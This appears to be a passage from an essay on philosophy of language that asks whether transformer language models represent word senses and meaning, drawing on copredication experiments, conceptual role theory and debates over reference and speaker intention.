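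The transformer's fixed starting vector distinguishes it from Elman's account less sharply than it seems to. In the simplest network Elman describes, each word has its own input unit, and the weights leading from that unit are also fixed after training. Elman quotes an earlier description of such networks by James McClelland and colleagues, in which a word "exerts the same force" at each occurrence and the context adds other forces. Both designs therefore store something constant for each word, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it a meaning.

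Grindrod also uses the transformer theory to take a position in a debate about how far meaning depends on context. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" could be true when the speaker is choosing a decoration and false when the speaker is identifying the plant. Contextualists hold that context can change what any word contributes in this way, even a word like *green*, which doesn't require information from the context as *I* and *here* do. Radical contextualists add that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. Minimalists reply that every sentence has a literal content, which comes from its grammar and the stored meanings of its words, even if speakers often use the sentence to convey something else.

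The transformer theory lies between these positions. As contextualists would expect, the layers adjust the vector of practically every word, whether or not the word requires a context. But Grindrod argues that the starting vector is also a real meaning, as minimalists would expect. It has the same length as the later vectors, and words with similar meanings have similar starting vectors. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of *horse* include *cattle*, *cow* and *bike*. The theory departs from minimalism because a transformer has no obvious fixed meaning for a whole sentence. If "London is the capital of France" comes before "Birds fly", the vectors for *birds* and *fly* change.

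The vectors' equal length is weak evidence that they represent the same kind of thing, since a temperature and a price are both single numbers. A better reason to think so is that each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so part of the starting vector can remain in the later ones.

Homonyms are a bigger problem. The nearest neighbours of *rock* in BERT's table of starting vectors include *stone* (cosine 0.46), *metal* (0.38), *pop* (0.37) and *punk* (0.34). This puts the core meaning of *rock* somewhere between geology and music, a meaning no speaker has in mind. Grindrod acknowledges that the theory treats homonyms in a way that is plausible only for polysemous words. The result would be less strange if the starting vector were a weighted sum of senses, as Arora and colleagues found for static embeddings. The vector would then be closer to a compressed list of senses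 than to a core meaning, and the transformer would combine elements of all three accounts.

The theory also assumes that language models interpret sentences, so it cannot be evidence for the third premise. Grindrod offers a more cautious reading, on which a transformer only shows one way interpretation could work. Even this is useful in the debate about context, because Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore have argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. Their argument is less convincing given that a chatbot adjusts its representation of every word to the context and still holds a conversation, although it also relies on a fixed starting vector for each word.

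### Sentences that use two senses at once

In "The newspaper fired its editor and got wet from the rain", *newspaper* refers to both an organisation and an object. Linguists call this copredication. It is a problem for the list account because half of the sentence makes no sense whichever entry the reader selects. A core meaning that covers both the organisation and the object avoids this problem.

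But a core meaning should not allow every combination of senses. *Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013) accepts "Liverpool is a large city and voted Labour" but rejects "Liverpool is a large city and won the cup", even though *Liverpool* can refer to a football club. People also find it odd to say that someone took a door off its hinges and walked through it. An account of polysemy therefore has to explain why some related senses combine better than others.

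Haber and Poesio measured how well a word's senses combine by joining pairs of their short sentences and asking 192 people to rate how acceptable the results were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.83 when both halves used the same sense, 0.64 for related senses and 0.41 for unrelated ones. Acceptability therefore varies by degree, so copredication is a poor test for separating polysemy from homonymy. People also agreed with one another much less about acceptability than about similarity of meaning.

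The researchers then checked whether senses with similar vectors combine better. The table shows the correlation between the acceptability ratings and each measure of similarity:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| word2vec, sentence average | 0.31 |
| ELMo | 0.52 |
| BERT-large | 0.55 |
| BERT-base | 0.56 |
| People's ratings of similarity | 0.70 |

The contextual models predicted acceptability considerably better than averaged static vectors did, but less well than people's similarity ratings did. The models processed the two original sentences separately and never received the joined one. The experiment therefore shows that their vectors contain information about which senses combine well, but it does not show how a model represents a word used in two senses at once.

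In principle, a single vector can represent both senses, much as a static vector combines several senses in a sum, and later layers could use each part separately. In a GPT-type model, *newspaper* comes before *fired* and *wet*, so the vectors at those two words can each draw on the relevant part of its vector. This would explain how copredication is possible, but not why it fails for *Liverpool* and the cup, which the model would have to learn from text. Researchers could test this by comparing the vector of *newspaper* in the joined sentence with its vectors in the two separate sentences, and by asking the model questions about each half of the joined sentence.

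Some critics have tested chatbots by asking them about words with several senses. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) gives an example in which "newspaper" means both a wet copy that falls off a table and the organisation that fires its editor. When asked whether "the wet newspaper" could replace "my favorite newspaper" in the sentence about the firing, the chatbot failed to distinguish the two senses. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reports a similar failure with *Barcelona* as a city, its citizens and a football team. These are single examples from older models, so they are little evidence about what current models can do. A model may also have interpreted a sentence correctly even if it fails to list a word's senses when asked.

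### Meaning without reference

Even if a model represents senses, it may lack something essential to meaning, which would undermine the fourth premise. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system cannot learn this relation from form alone. In one of their thought experiments, an octopus listens in on a conversation between two people and learns to predict their words. It might use *coconut* perfectly in conversation but be unable to pick out a coconut from other objects.

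Lake and Murphy make a more detailed case. They argue that words get their meaning from concepts, which also connect to perception and action. Knowledge of word meanings should therefore allow people to do at least five things:

- describe what they see, such as a dirty knife on the table
- choose words to suit their goals, such as asking for a butter knife
- respond to instructions
- understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
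- change their beliefs when someone tells them something

Vectors that represent only similarity are not enough to link words to things in the world. Knowing that *sheep* is close to *goat*, for example, does not help anyone recognise a sheep. Lake and Murphy mainly criticised models that learned from text alone. Many later models also process images and carry out instructions, so these abilities no longer separate people from machines as clearly. Lake and Murphy's criticism still applies to the evidence from sense distinctions, since nearly all of it concerns text.

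Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible stamp, such as a barcode or a radio tag. Something is a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of that role. Text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as the moon's movements can reveal the law of gravity.

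Conceptual role theory fits the fourth premise well. The two meanings of *bank* have different roles, so a model that separates them has learned something about both. But similar vectors alone do not establish a role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. For example, a model should be able to infer that someone can sit on a river bank and that a savings bank can go bankrupt. Word sense disambiguation scores and cosine similarities do not directly test whether a model can make such inferences.

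A model's ability to distinguish senses cannot settle whether meaning requires reference. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number. If someone replaced every piece in the vocabulary with its own meaningless label, training would proceed exactly as before. The model would still separate the senses of the label for *bank*, and every cosine, probe and swap would give the same result. Supporters of conceptual role theory can accept this, because the relations between the labels would be the same. For Bender and Koller, it would illustrate that the model lacks a connection between words and things outside language.

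Piantadosi and Hill's partial answer is that the relations learned from text may resemble those in the world. They cite studies in which text-only models recovered much of the structure of colours and needed only a few examples to connect their vectors to real colours. In that case, text would leave out less than the octopus thought experiment suggests, but a model would still need those few examples.

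John Searle made another version of the objection in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese follows rules for arranging Chinese characters, and the answers convince native speakers. Searle concluded that following such rules is not understanding. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that the division between form and meaning is artificial, because even following the rules requires identifying each symbol and its position. Havlík also treats the success of neural networks as evidence against Searle. But Searle already assumed that the answers were convincing, so neither better answers nor better scores on word-sense tests refute his argument.

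*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 survey in which about half of language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Which sense a model's own words have

Sense distinctions matter more when a model produces an ambiguous word itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such a word has a definite meaning only if the speaker intends one. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and assumes she meant the equipment, yet what she said seems false. Her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, appears to determine what *bat* meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a language model has no such intentions,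 there is no fact about which kind of bat its sentence concerns.

Piantadosi and Hill anticipated part of this argument by suggesting that a model's words express a meaning if they come from an internal state with the right conceptual role. Contextual vectors are plausible candidates. If a model has been writing about caves, its vector at *bat* should make *wings* more likely to follow than *cricket*, and the swapping experiments show that such vectors affect what comes next. The model would then have a state that determines the word's sense, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this state is an intention.

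The model's internal state may also leave the sense open. If a text begins with "A bat is stuck in the window", a GPT-type model has only *A* and *bat* to determine its vector at *bat*. It might continue with the animal in some runs and the equipment in others. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having a model continue the same sentence many times. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker could not sincerely say the sentence without having one sense in mind, unless she was repeating someone else's words.

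Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend their argument to words in general, so settling the sense of *bat* would not be enough to answer it. They argue that sounds and letters have no meaning of their own, and that speakers' intentions also determine which conventions apply. In Toronto, *boot* refers to footwear, but in Britain it can also refer to a car's storage space. Showing that a model separates these two uses does not show that it intentionally follows either convention.

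A different reply is that a model can inherit reference from the people whose text it learned from. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that people refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses the name, and that language models may refer to things in the same way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* traces this idea to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who argued that reference can depend on a word's history of use.

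An ambiguous word such as *bat* has at least two such histories, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. Something has to connect each occurrence of the word to one of them. When Sita repeats a sentence without knowing which kind of bat it was about, the original speaker's intention makes the connection. A newly generated sentence has no original speaker, so the connection would have to come from the context and the model's own state. A contextual vector could provide it, but a static vector could not, because it is the same for every occurrence of the word.
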